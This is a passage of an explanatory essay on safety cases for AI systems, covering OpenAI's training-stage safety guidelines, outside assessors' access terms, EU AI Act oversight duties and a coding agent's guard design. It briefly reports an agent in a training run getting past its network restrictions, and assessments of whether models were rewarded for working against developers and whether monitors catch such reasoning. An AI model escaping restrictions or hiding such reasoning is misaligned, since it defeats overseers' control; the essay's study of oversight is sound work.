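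The AI literature that Feakins and colleagues reviewed concentrates on the moment of deployment. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and argues from the results that releasing it is acceptable. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, where testing is only one step. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision that someone has already made.

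The coding agent shows why a safety case should be started early. The company moved the production credential from the harness to the guard because an early analysis showed that a faulty harness holding the credential could bypass the guard. If the company had started its safety case a week before launch, it would have had to either rebuild the harness or argue that thousands of lines of untested code were reliable. Under that pressure, it would probably have chosen to argue, because that is less work.

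Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise does briefly discuss earlier stages of development. They also expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly on large neural networks. A safety case for a small rule-based guard can therefore borrow much more from the older industries than one for the model it guards.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

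OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions. The paper moves the safety case to an earlier stage, arguing that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, so the guidelines are weaker than a rule that no training may proceed without a safety case.

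According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, someone other than the safety case's author writes a "dissent report" that identifies flaws in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. Under the guidelines, the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If a new security flaw undermines a case, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

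These are good rules, especially the veto, which lets a single doubtful reviewer stop a run. But the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the reviewers include a leader of the research organisation. On IEC 61508's scale of independence, this ranks below review by a separate organisation. The guidelines do call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

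By November, OpenAI had extended its reviews to those later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It describes several layers of protection, so that no safeguard has to prevent harm alone. Internal groups may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

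### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and see documents from its safety cases.

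The assessors can examine far more than the public can, including unreleased models and training data. Apollo's work resembles an AAL-2 audit in duration and access. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

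Mother Jones concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the terms support part of its complaint. An assessor who suspects that practice differs from the documents needs to talk to the people who do the work, and a company that chooses which of them the assessor meets can steer the assessor away from the problem without lying. The right to report a refusal is a useful protection, but only if the assessor already knows what to ask.

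Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise, and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is the most important gap for anyone judging a guard, because a safety case that is sound on paper can still fail if staff leave an alert unanswered or switch off a control for a test.

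Outside reviewers also have little time. After the attack on Hugging Face, the three outside investigators had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

### What law and voluntary agreements require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating guards directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. After a delay adopted in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in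 regulated products. The software company's coding agent probably does not count as high-risk, since it repairs reports and databases.

In the United States, Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits starting in 2028. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls.

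Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 sets a maximum failure rate for a guard, and nor does the accord's commitment to assessment. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers have to state in the instructions for use. Aviation guidance, by comparison, defines "extremely improbable" numerically.

Future standards might fill this gap. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. In a proposal reported on 1 December, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. But the thresholds would not measure how often a model's safeguards fail. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might play.

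For now, the software company and its customers have to agree on a figure themselves. If a customer wants no more than one unauthorised change in ten years, the contract should state that limit, define an unauthorised change, list the events that make the safety case lapse, and give the customer the right to send a reviewer who can query the database.
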